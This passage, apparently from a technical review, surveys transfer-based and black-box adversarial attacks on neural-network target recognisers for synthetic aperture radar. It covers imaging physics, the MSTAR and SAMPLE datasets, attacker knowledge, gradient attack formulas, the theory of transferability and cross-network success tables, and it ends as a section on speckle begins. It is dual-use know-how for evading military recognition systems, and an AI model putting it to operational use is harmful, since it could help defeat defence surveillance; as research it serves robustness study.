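# Transferable, universal and black-box adversarial attacks on SAR target recognition models

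## What does a radar target recogniser do, and what might an attacker know about it?

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes detailed images of the ground from an aircraft, drone or satellite, using microwaves instead of light. It works at night and through cloud, so it is useful for military reconnaissance, watching shipping and surveying damage after disasters. Automatic target recognition (ATR) assigns an object in such an image to a class, for instance a type of tank or truck. Over the past decade, deep neural networks have become the usual tool for ATR in published research. An attacker can make these networks misclassify an object by making a small, carefully chosen change to the image, even though a person would notice little or no difference. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the network under attack the victim model.

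Many demonstrations of this weakness give the attacker a copy of the victim model. An opponent in the field would rarely have one, and would have to rely on what they could learn from the radar, the vehicles and the published literature. How much they could learn depends on how the radar works.

### How the radar forms an image

A SAR sends out pulses as its platform moves along a path, and records the strength of each echo and its phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which it arrives. Resolution along the line of sight depends on the pulse's bandwidth B, the span of frequencies it covers. Two points must be at least c/2B apart in that direction to show separately, where c is the speed of light. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a radar with a bandwidth of 1,200 MHz, which gives 12.5 cm, consistent with the reported resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 m. Resolution in the other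 direction depends on the angle through which the platform views the object as it flies past. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a resolution of 0.3 m requires an arc of about 3°. That stretch of flight path acts as an antenna far longer than any aircraft could carry, which is why it is called a "synthetic aperture".

A computation called focusing turns the echoes into an image. *Improving SAR Automatic Target Recognition Models with Transfer Learning from Simulated Data* (Malmgren-Hansen, Kusk and colleagues, 2017) uses one common method, back-projection. For each pixel, the computer calculates the distance between the radar and the spot the pixel represents at every moment of the flight, corrects the phase of each echo for that distance, and adds the echoes up. Echoes from that spot reinforce one another, while the others largely cancel. The same addition of waves produces speckle, which makes even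 a uniform field of grass look grainy, because each pixel contains many small reflectors whose echoes reinforce or cancel one another by chance. Speckle is multiplicative, meaning it is stronger where the image is brighter.

A recogniser usually receives a chip, a small image cut out around one object. A vehicle appears in the chip as a cluster of bright points and looks very little like it would in a photograph. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, explain these points as scattering centres, strong reflections from corners and flat plates. A dark shadow lies behind the vehicle, where the beam did not reach the ground. Everything else is clutter, the return from grass, soil or trees. Bray and Erteza (2021), in *Next-Gen SAR ATR*, a presentation on the recognisers of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, report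 that the vehicle often covers only a few hundred pixels. An MSTAR chip, the standard one in research, has 16,384 pixels.

A target's radar image changes with the viewing angle. Azimuth is the compass direction from which the radar views the object. If a vehicle turns a few degrees, some corners stop reflecting towards the radar and others start, but the shadow still points away from the radar, so the new image is not just a rotated copy of the old one. The depression angle, at which the radar looks down, affects the shadow's length. On level ground, a vehicle 2.5 m high casts a shadow about 9.3 m long at a depression angle of 15°, but only 2.5 m long at 45°. The depression angle also affects layover, which occurs when the top of a tall object is nearer to the radar than its base and therefore appears displaced towards the radar in the image.

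These changes make recognisers less accurate. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on 40 vehicle types at some depression angles and tested it at others, holding the amount of training data fixed. When the network was trained at only one angle, its accuracy at that angle was 83 to 89%. Accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Shaya suspects that changes in shadow length, layover and dominant scatterers cause the drop, but did not test this.

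### From chip to class

A neural network receives a chip as a grid of numbers. In the small network that Malmgren-Hansen and colleagues used, the first layer slides twelve filters, each 5 × 5 pixels, across a chip of 128 × 128 pixels and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. A pooling step then keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. Two more rounds of filtering and pooling follow, with 36 and 72 filters, and the result passes through a layer of 56 values to ten outputs, one per class. The outputs are probabilities that sum to one, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Trained from scratch, this network reached 93.2% on the standard MSTAR test, compared with about 99% for recent networks.

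Training adjusts the filters and other weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the network gives to the true class y. An attacker who has the weights can instead keep them fixed, calculate how the loss changes with each pixel, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

Fielded recognisers may work differently. The Sandia system that Bray and Erteza present first picks vehicle-like objects out of the scene, then discards clutter, then names the vehicle. It uses machine learning to discard clutter and a template method to name the vehicle. The template method compares the relative brightness of pixels with statistical models of each vehicle type, built entirely from simulated images. An army demonstrator built on this system names 34 military vehicles. The attack literature deals almost entirely with neural networks that classify a ready-made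 chip, so its results do not automatically carry over to such a system.

### The public image sets

Most of the experiments use the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) benchmark. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA collected it between 1995 and 1997 with an airborne Sandia radar, operating in X-band (a wavelength of about 3 cm) at a resolution of 0.3 m. The usual ten classes are two tanks (T-62 and T-72), four lighter armoured vehicles (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), a self-propelled howitzer (2S1), an anti-aircraft gun (ZSU-23-4), a truck (ZIL-131) and a bulldozer (D7). The radar imaged each vehicle from all sides, at angles a degree or two apart.

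Under the standard protocol, a network trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and is tested on images taken at 15°. There are 3,671 training and 3,203 test chips if all three BMP-2s and all three T-72s are included, or 2,747 and 2,425 with one physical vehicle per class. The two-degree difference is small compared with the gaps that Shaya studied, and a network can also score well on MSTAR by using the background clutter. Anyone can download the images, since the US Air Force's Sensor Data Management System lists MSTAR among its public datasets in *Available Data*. An attacker can therefore have the exact training data of an MSTAR network. This is convenient for research, but the research is meant to represent attackers who don't have that data.

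SAMPLE is one of three other datasets that recur. It pairs 1,345 measured images of ten vehicles from the MSTAR programme with synthetic images at the same viewing angles, over azimuths from 10° to 80°. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes adjusting computer models of the vehicles to match photographs from the original collection, down to small hatches, because parts about as large as the wavelength alter the echo.

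Malmgren-Hansen and colleagues simulated all of the SARSIM data from 14 vehicle models, ranging from motorbikes to tanks, that they downloaded from the web. The data cover seven depression angles between 15° and 45° and three kinds of ground.

ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues built to replace MSTAR, shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes and at four depression angles from 15° to 60°. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this total counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and finds 97,375 chips in the public release.

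### What counts as an adversarial example

Let x be a chip whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, y its true class, and f the victim model, which returns one score per class. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, an image of the same size as x, such that

argmax f(x + δ) ≠ y, subject to |δᵢⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel (i, j).

"Argmax" picks the class with the highest score, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel may change. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* (Peng, Peng, Yong and colleagues, 2022) states the problem in this form and sets ε to 16/255, a common choice in later work on SAR.

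An attack that meets the condition above is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance and needs argmax f(x + δ) = t, which is harder. The difference would matter in practice, because a tank classified as a truck may escape attention, while one classified as an anti-aircraft gun may attract more.

A limit of 16/255 allows each pixel in a greyscale image to change by up to 16 brightness levels on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), which is 6.3% of the full range. A pixel at level 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. All 16,384 pixels of a chip may change at once, some getting brighter and others darker. The limit is the same in dark and bright areas, so a shadow pixel at level 5 may rise to 21, about four times its original value, while a bright reflection at 240 changes by less than 7%.

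The number has no fixed meaning in terms of radar echoes, because it applies after the echoes are converted to grey levels. If the grey scale is logarithmic and spans 60 decibels, 16 levels amount to 3.8 decibels, an increase in amplitude of about half. On a linear scale, 16 levels are a fixed amount of amplitude, which is large compared with a shadow but small compared with a corner reflection. Experimenters also write δ straight into the image file, whereas an opponent on the ground would have to produce it by altering the echoes.

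The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of test images that the victim model misclassifies after the attack:

success rate = (number of images with argmax f(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / N × 100%,

where N is the number of images tested. Some papers call it the fooling rate or fooling ratio, and they differ on which images they count.

### What the attacker may know

An attacker who has the recogniser's weights can make it misclassify almost every image. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-step gradient attack with a budget of 16/255 on a ResNet-18, a standard image network. The network misclassified 99.63% of the measured SAMPLE images. Researchers call an attack that uses the weights a white-box attack, and one without access to them a black-box attack. Black-box attackers can differ widely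 in what they have.

| What the attacker has | What it permits |
|---|---|
| The victim model's weights | White-box attack: compute the perturbation from the victim model's own gradients |
| Its training images, but not its weights | Transfer attack: train a surrogate (a stand-in network) on the same images, compute the perturbation there and apply it to the victim model |
| Only facts about the sensor and the vehicles | Transfer attack from a surrogate trained on simulated images |
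| Its answers to chosen inputs | Query attack: try a perturbation, read the answer, adjust and try again |
| None of these | Transfer attack from a network trained for some other purpose, or plain noise, with little basis for predicting the result |

An attacker can combine the kinds of access in the table, for example by starting from a surrogate and refining the result with a few queries. The table doesn't cover what the attacker knows about the image itself. To fit a perturbation to one particular chip, the attacker has to know roughly what that chip will look like, including the angle from which the radar will view the vehicle. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern for every image, so the attacker doesn't need this knowledge and can compute the pattern with any kind of access in the table.

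Work on SAR usually assumes that an attacker can neither inspect a military recogniser nor query it. An attacker can query a commercial image recognition service on the internet by posing as a customer, but Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that the stakes in military recognition rule out this kind of cloud access. The 2022 paper by Peng and colleagues likewise assumes a system that allows no access to the model or its training data. The army demonstrator that Bray and Erteza describe fits this assumption, since it runs on board, inside the radar's own electronics. The assumption can still fail, because an opponent can capture equipment, and a developer who starts from a published network reveals part of the design. Shaya, for example, fine-tuned the public weights of SARATR-X, a large network pretrained on SAR images.

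An attacker without access to the recogniser can still learn about the radar from its transmissions. Anyone who receives its pulses can measure their frequency and bandwidth B, which gives the finest possible range resolution, c/2B. Peng and colleagues (2024) add that an attacker can obtain the viewing geometry by estimating the direction from which an airborne radar's signal arrives, or by looking up a satellite's orbit. The attacker also knows the exact shape and surroundings of the vehicles to be hidden, because they are the attacker's own. Together these facts are roughly the inputs required for a simulator.

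The simulation will still differ from what the real radar records. SAMPLE's makers list some of the reasons: they assume flat, empty ground, their vehicle models have no dents or dirt, and their electromagnetic calculation is an approximation. The attacker must also guess the victim model's architecture, its list of classes and how it converts echoes to grey levels. But if the defender also trains on simulated images, as Sandia does, the two sides' training data may be more alike than a comparison of simulated with measured images would suggest.

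Researchers came to this closed setting late. Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples for photographs in 2014, and Peng and colleagues (2024) date the first SAR studies to 2020. Those studies found that an attacker with full access can mislead radar networks about as easily as networks for photographs. Later groups tried to make perturbations physically plausible, such as by moving or adding scattering centres, or to make them transfer better between networks, but they generally gave the attacker access to the victim model or its training images. In their 2022 paper, Peng and colleagues allowed neither, training their surrogates on SARSIM and attacking networks trained on MSTAR. In the 2024 paper, they trained surrogates on one half of SAMPLE and attacked networks trained on the other. Other work still assumes more access. In *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR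 ATR*, Su, Quan and Cai (2025) choose their perturbations by weighing visual similarity against the victim model's accuracy, which an attacker without access to that model could not measure.

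## Why would an image made to fool one network fool another?

Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, describe how an input designed to fool a deep neural network can also fool a kernel method, which works on different principles. They infer that learning algorithms draw similar boundaries between classes regardless of how they are built. How similar two networks must be for an attack to transfer can be calculated, starting from how the attacker computes a perturbation.

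### Climbing the surrogate's loss

The gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL(f(x), y), gives for each pixel the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

The sign is +1 or −1, so it makes no difference how steep or shallow a pixel's gradient is.

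Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. Many versions start from a random point within the budget. Ten steps of 1.6/255 are a common setting for a budget of 16/255.

### How much of the attack reaches the victim

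Write g_s for the surrogate's gradient at x and g_v for the victim's. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss changes by about Σᵢ g_v,ᵢ δᵢ. An attacker who has the victim's weights chooses δ = ε · sign(g_v) and gains ε · Σᵢ |g_v,ᵢ|, the most that the budget allows. An attacker who has only the surrogate uses δ = ε · sign(g_s) instead, and the victim's loss rises by about

ε · Σᵢ sign(g_s,ᵢ) · g_v,ᵢ.

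Every pixel on which the two gradients agree in sign adds |g_v,ᵢ| to this sum, and every pixel on which they disagree subtracts it. Let p be the fraction of the victim's total gradient, Σᵢ |g_v,ᵢ|, that lies on pixels where the signs agree. The gain is then

ε · (p − (1 − p)) · Σᵢ |g_v,ᵢ| = (2p − 1) × the white-box gain.

At p = 0.5, the attacker gains nothing. The gain is a tenth of the white-box gain at p = 0.55 and half of it at p = 0.75. Below p = 0.5, the perturbation raises the victim network's confidence in the correct class.

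A tenth of the white-box effect can be enough to change the victim's prediction. Suppose the victim's gradient has a magnitude of 0.01 at each of the 16,384 pixels of an MSTAR chip. With a budget of 16/255, the white-box attack raises the loss by 10.3, and the surrogate's perturbation at p = 0.55 raises it by 1.03. If the victim gave the true class a probability of 95% before the surrogate's attack, that probability falls to 34%, and another class may well overtake the true one. Random noise of the same size would typically change the loss by only 0.08, because the effects of different pixels mostly cancel. The effect of a slight but consistent agreement grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the early explanations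 of adversarial examples relied on the same near-linear behaviour of deep networks.

The calculation assumes that the victim's gradient is constant across the perturbation. The error from this assumption grows roughly with ε², so going from 4/255 to 16/255 multiplies the linear gain by four and the leading error term by sixteen. Clipping also limits the perturbation, since a shadow pixel at level 5 can darken by only 5 levels. A higher loss does not guarantee a misclassification, because a victim that separates its classes by a wide margin can tolerate a larger increase in loss before its prediction changes.

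PGD computes its later gradients at points some way from x, where the two networks may agree less. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 surrogate on 1,000 photographs compatible with ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. Taking ten steps instead of one raised the success rate on the surrogate from 49.2% to 99.6%, but lowered it on another network, VGG-16, from 54.6% to 36.5%. The extra steps had fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate.

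### Why the gradients might agree

The derivation makes agreement between gradients the immediate cause of transfer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measure it by the cosine similarity

S = (g_s · g_v) / (‖g_s‖ ‖g_v‖),

which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It equals 2p − 1 if every pixel has a gradient of the same magnitude, and does so on average if the gradients are jointly normal. Peng and colleagues later measured gradient similarity on SAMPLE. If alignment were all that mattered, transfer would be best between similar architectures trained on similar data, it would be about as good in one direction as in the other, and the gain would grow in proportion to the budget.

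The gradient of a smooth surrogate remains useful farther from the original image x because it changes slowly as the image changes. A direction that raises the loss at x therefore still raises it at the edge of the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over images, where smaller values mean a smoother network. On this account, the surrogate's training method matters more than its architecture, smoothness helps most at large budgets, and a smooth network may be a good surrogate for a rough one but not the reverse.

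Zhang and colleagues combine the two in a lower bound on the probability of transfer. It has the form C − k√(1 − S), where C and k are positive and S is the lowest similarity over all images. Making the surrogate smoother or more accurate on clean images raises the bound. Because S is a worst case, the bound shows the direction of each factor's effect but is of little use for predicting the success rate for a particular pair of networks.

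A third explanation is that both networks rely on the same fragile patterns in the training data. Training images may contain patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Two networks trained on the same images would both learn these patterns, so an attack on the patterns would fool both. If this is right, transfer should depend heavily on the training data and little on the architecture, and even a small perturbation budget should be enough. This explanation is hard to separate from the first, because networks that rely on the same patterns will tend to have aligned gradients. It is better understood as a reason the gradients align than as a competing explanation.

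The evidence supports alignment as part of the explanation. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) marked each pixel by whether its gradient was positive, negative or close to zero, and compared these maps between networks. Maps from ordinary networks had almost nothing in common, but those from networks trained on adversarial examples to resist them (adversarial training) resembled one another. PGD examples also transferred better between the adversarially trained networks, once the researchers adjusted for how hard each victim was to fool with full access.

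But cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why transfer differs by direction. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks crafted on Inception-v3, a convolutional (filter-based) network, fooled ViT-B/16 much less often than attacks crafted on ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. A difference in either smoothness or the two victims' margins could produce this asymmetry.

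A shared architecture doesn't guarantee transfer either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues took two ResNet-50s, one trained normally and one trained adversarially, and used PGD at 4/255 to make examples on each and test them on the other. The normal network's examples fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, and the adversarially trained network's examples fooled the normal one 5.6% of the time.

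In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, altering a surrogate's training data greatly reduced how often its adversarial images fooled another network. They trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial images made with the ordinary surrogate fooled a ResNet-50 54.3% of the time at 4/255. The rate fell to 18.5% when the surrogate was trained with strong Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and to 13.5% with strong Cutmix, which pastes part of one image into another. All four kinds of alteration tested reduced gradient similarity. The alterations that produced the best classifiers of clean images also produced the worst surrogates, so an attacker cannot choose a surrogate by its test accuracy. Gradient similarity would probably also fall if the attacker's training images differed from the defender's, but by an unknown amount.

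### Methods that raise transfer

Computer vision researchers have proposed more than a hundred transfer attacks. Most keep the formula δ = ε · sign(g_s) and try to raise p by replacing g_s with a gradient that agrees with the gradients of more victim models. Methods designed for SAR often build on these attacks.

Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients,

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁,

and steps in the direction of its sign. The factor μ sets how much of the past to keep. Components that flip from step to step cancel out, and those that persist along the whole path remain. This addresses the weakness of plain PGD, whose later steps follow local bends in the surrogate's loss.

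With input diversity, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so a direction that works only for one exact arrangement of pixels has less influence. Translation-invariant gradients apply the same idea to shifts. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, so the attacker blurs a single gradient with a Gaussian filter, which gives neighbouring pixels similar signs.

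An ensemble averages the outputs or losses of several surrogates. The derivation shows both why this works and where it stops. Suppose that any two networks, the victim included, have gradients of equal length with a cosine similarity of ρ. The average gradient of k surrogates then has a similarity to the victim's of

ρ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.1, using four surrogates instead of one raises this from 0.10 to 0.175, which increases the expected gain by about three-quarters. Even an unlimited number would raise it only to √ρ, or about 0.32, because averaging removes what is specific to each surrogate but not what is specific to the victim.

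Feature-level attacks change the loss to disturb the values in one of the surrogate's middle layers, because other networks may compute similar features there. Attackers can also train a separate network, called a generator, to output a perturbation in a single pass, without computing gradients during the attack. Its training averages over many images, which favours patterns that work widely. Some generators trained on paintings or cartoons produce perturbations that also work on photographs.

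The table gives attack success rates from the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues at a perturbation limit of 16/255, averaged here over three convolutional networks and four transformers, all undefended.

| Attack from a ResNet-50 | Surrogate itself | Other convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
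| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Momentum and input diversity | 98.7% | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| Momentum and translation-invariant gradients | 97.8% | 47.9% | 18.5% |
| Pixel2Feature, a feature-level attack | 100.0% | 93.2% | 69.5% |

Adding the three convolutional networks to the ResNet-50 as surrogates raised the momentum attack's success rate on the transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. A generator called LTP reached 94.1% on one transformer, Swin, and 53.5% on another, ViT. Blurring the gradient did not help against these victims, but it raised the average success rate against five defended systems from 31.5% to 37.7%. Several newer gradient-based attacks did worse than an older one, which Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

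These rates depend heavily on the perturbation budget. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made adversarial images on a ResNet-50 with OPS, the strongest attack in their comparison, and tested them on three other ordinary networks. The attack succeeded on 71.9% of images at 16/255 but on only 14.3% at 4/255. When it had to produce a chosen class, it succeeded on only 11.7% at 16/255. The researchers suspect that large perturbations often succeed by damaging the image, in which case high rates overstate how much the networks have in common. But size alone cannot explain the result, because plain PGD at 16/255 fooled the same three networks only 6.2% of the time.

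### The dispute over robust surrogates

Adversarial training makes a network smoother, which should make it a better surrogate. But it also changes the training data, which should make the network less aligned with ordinary victims. Researchers have proposed using slightly robust surrogates since at least *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). Zhang and colleagues found that transfer first rose and then fell as they trained surrogates against stronger perturbations. Smoothness improved quickly before levelling off, while gradient similarity kept falling.

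Two recent studies reached opposite conclusions about ordinary victims. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary version and a robust version trained against perturbations of 2/255. It applied a momentum attack with a budget of 16/255 to 2,000 ImageNet photographs. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) ran nine attacks across 181 models, with budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Its defended models came from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. The table shows the share of images that the victims misclassified. For the second study, it uses results from the middle-ranked of the three defended surrogates.

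| Study and budget | Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Robust victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | No attack | 21.7% | 35.7% |
| | Ordinary | 67.1% | 51.9% |
| | Robust | 73.4% | 86.8% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | No attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| | Ordinary | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| | Robust | 32.4% | 32.6% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
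| | Ordinary | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| | Robust | 26.8% | 21.3% |

Both studies found that robust surrogates produce more effective attacks on robust victims than ordinary surrogates do. For ordinary victims, Awad and colleagues found that robust surrogates had a modest advantage, while Fenaux and colleagues found that they had a large disadvantage. The advantage Awad and colleagues found did not hold for every pair of networks. Adversarial images made with an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 cut the accuracy of the larger EfficientNet-B7 to 14.4%, whereas those made with a robust EfficientNet-B0 cut it only to 22.9%.

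Awad and colleagues attribute their result to shared features. On a photograph of an ostrich, their robust DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that perturbing the parts of an object affects more networks than perturbing its texture. A few such pictures are weak evidence for a general mechanism, and the explanation does not fit the results of Fenaux and colleagues for ordinary victim networks.

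Differences in budget and defence strength probably explain much of the disagreement. Awad and colleagues combined mildly robust surrogates with a large budget, which is where smoothness should help most. Fenaux and colleagues combined smaller budgets with models built to withstand perturbations of that size, so their surrogates had probably lost more alignment. Zhang and colleagues' results on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fit this explanation. Adversarial training raised a surrogate's success rate against VGG-16 from 61.7% to 96.5% at 16/255, but only from 11.2% to 14.7% at 4/255. The best degree of robustness also varied with the dataset and the budget.

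Wang, Zheng and colleagues also found a strong effect at 16/255, where PGD from a robust Swin transformer fooled ordinary victims 78.5% of the time. They compared this with 6.2% from an ordinary ResNet-50. That comparison exaggerates what robustness alone contributes, because the two surrogates also differ in architecture and one of the four victims in the robust Swin's test was an ordinary Swin.

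It is less clear whether a more robust surrogate is better for attacking a robust victim. Fenaux and colleagues used ten defended CIFAR-10 models of increasing robustness and found that the correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that the degree of robustness matters little, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

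An attacker without access to the victim model may not know whether it is robust, and a wrong guess can make the attack much less successful. In one of the attacks that Fenaux and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, ordinary victims misclassified 85.6% of the images made with an ordinary surrogate, while defended victims misclassified 15.7%. With a defended surrogate, the figures were 29.8% and 29.5%.

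## How well do attacks transfer between networks trained on the same radar images?

In most radar studies of transfer, researchers train several networks on the same images, the standard MSTAR training set. They use one network, the surrogate, to perturb the test images, then test the others, the victims, on the perturbed images. The networks differ only in their architecture and the randomness of training, which makes this an easy case for the attacker.

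The earliest radar studies mostly reused attacks designed for photographs. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Shallow-Feature Attack on SAR Images* (Lin, Pan et al., 2023) summarises two of these studies. Chen and colleagues compared optical and SAR scene classifiers and found that adversarial images often transferred better between the SAR classifiers. Li and colleagues attacked SAR scene and vehicle classifiers and found that the errors were concentrated in a few classes.

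If different networks tend to misclassify perturbed images as the same few classes, an image pushed towards one of those classes on the surrogate is already close to being misclassified by the victim. For example, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, perturbed an image of a 2S1 howitzer using the network VGG16, and both VGG16 and a different network, AlexNet, then classified it as a T-62 tank.

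### Transfer from a plain momentum attack

Papers that introduce a new attack usually compare it with an older one, and these baselines show how well attacks transfer without any method made for radar. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM*, trained ten networks on MSTAR. Eight are convolutional, and two, PVTv2 and MobileViTv2, use the attention layers of vision transformers. The baseline is the momentum attack described above, with ten steps and a budget of 0.06, or about 15/255. Wan and colleagues calculate the success rate over the images that the victim classified correctly before the attack.

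Each row of the table is a surrogate and each column is a victim. The figures are rounded success rates in per cent, and the averages were added for this report.

| Surrogate | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 | A-ConvNet | MobileNet | SqueezeNet | PVTv2 | MobileViTv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | – | 11 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | 35 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 17 |
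| VGG16 | 61 | – | 58 | 56 | 40 | 55 | 41 | 43 | 26 | 30 | 46 |
| ResNet18 | 13 | 10 | – | 21 | 14 | 39 | 26 | 15 | 14 | 5 | 17 |
| ResNet50 | 8 | 12 | 11 | – | 21 | 16 | 23 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| InceptionV3 | 29 | 31 | 66 | 38 | – | 65 | 31 | 39 | 12 | 28 | 38 |
| A-ConvNet | 20 | 16 | 30 | 21 | 12 | – | 29 | 15 | 22 | 9 | 19 |
| MobileNet | 16 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 18 | – | 19 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| SqueezeNet | 20 | 10 | 21 | 18 | 6 | 41 | 31 | – | 18 | 18 | 20 |
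| PVTv2 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 18 | 8 | – | 11 | 11 |
| MobileViTv2 | 14 | 16 | 19 | 18 | 8 | 44 | 30 | 18 | 52 | – | 24 |
| Average | 21 | 14 | 26 | 23 | 15 | 35 | 29 | 21 | 20 | 15 | 22 |

The attack fooled its surrogate every time but fooled other networks only 22% of the time on average. The choice of surrogate affected transfer more than the choice of victim. Average success rates ranged from 11 to 46% depending on the surrogate, and from 14 to 35% depending on the victim.

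Transfer is also far from symmetric. Images made on VGG16 fooled AlexNet 61% of the time, while images made on AlexNet fooled VGG16 only 11% of the time. Similarly, images made on InceptionV3 fooled ResNet18 66% of the time, compared with 14% in the other direction. VGG16 and InceptionV3 are the two best surrogates and the two hardest victims to fool. Unusually smooth losses could explain both, but Wan and colleagues did not measure smoothness.

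A network's accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to how easily it is fooled or how well it works as a surrogate. A-ConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, had the highest accuracy of the ten networks (99.8%) and was the easiest to fool. VGG16 had the third-lowest accuracy (95.6%) and was the best surrogate.

The same baseline gave very different results in another laboratory, which casts doubt on the conclusion that an attacker should train a VGG16 and avoid a ResNet50. In *TAN*, Du and colleagues (2023) trained six convolutional networks on MSTAR and ran a momentum attack between them. On average, the victim networks misclassified 63% of the images, almost three times the rate that Wan and colleagues found. The perturbations were no larger than Wan and colleagues', with an average Euclidean norm of about 3.6, equivalent to changing every pixel by 7/255.

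Three architectures appear in both studies. With ResNet50 as the surrogate and InceptionV3 as the victim, the momentum attack succeeded on 21% of images in Wan and colleagues' study and 82% in Du and colleagues' study. ResNet50 was the second-worst of ten surrogates in one study and the second-best of six in the other.

The two groups count successes differently, but this explains little of their disagreement. Du and colleagues include images that the victim misclassified before the attack, but these make up only 1 to 4% of the total. Differences in training are a more likely cause. Wan and colleagues randomly flipped, rotated and brightened their training images, while Du and colleagues describe no such step. Zhang and colleagues had found with photographs that altering a surrogate's training data can greatly reduce transfer. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by training the same radar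 networks both ways, but the disagreement suggests that the table's results apply more to the ten particular trained networks than to their architectures in general.

The evidence on network size is also inconsistent. In experiments by Du and colleagues, the two lightweight networks were by far the worst surrogates for the momentum attack. Attack images made with MobileNet succeeded on other networks 41% of the time and those made with ShuffleNet 35%, compared with 66 to 81% for the other four surrogates. Lin and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from their own attack, in which shallow surrogates worked better against deep victims than deep surrogates did against shallow ones. But their success rates were all so low that the differences amount to a few percentage points.

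These baselines also don't settle whether attacks transfer better with radar images than with photographs, which is what Chen and colleagues observed. When computed on a ResNet50, the momentum attack fooled other convolutional networks on MSTAR 14% of the time in Wan and colleagues' tests and 80% of the time in Du and colleagues' tests. Wang, Ge and colleagues found a rate of about 50% with photographs. *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition* (2025) argues that attacks should transfer less well with radar images, because the images are noisy and their single channel makes it easier for a perturbation to overfit the surrogate.

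### Varying the speckle

Several SAR attack methods are designed around speckle noise. A network trained on a few thousand chips may respond to details of the speckle as well as to the vehicle, and another network may respond to different details. If the attacker computes every gradient on the same chip, the perturbation will partly exploit the surrogate's response to that chip's speckle. Changing the speckle before each step should average out this part of the perturbation, much as random resizing does for photographs.

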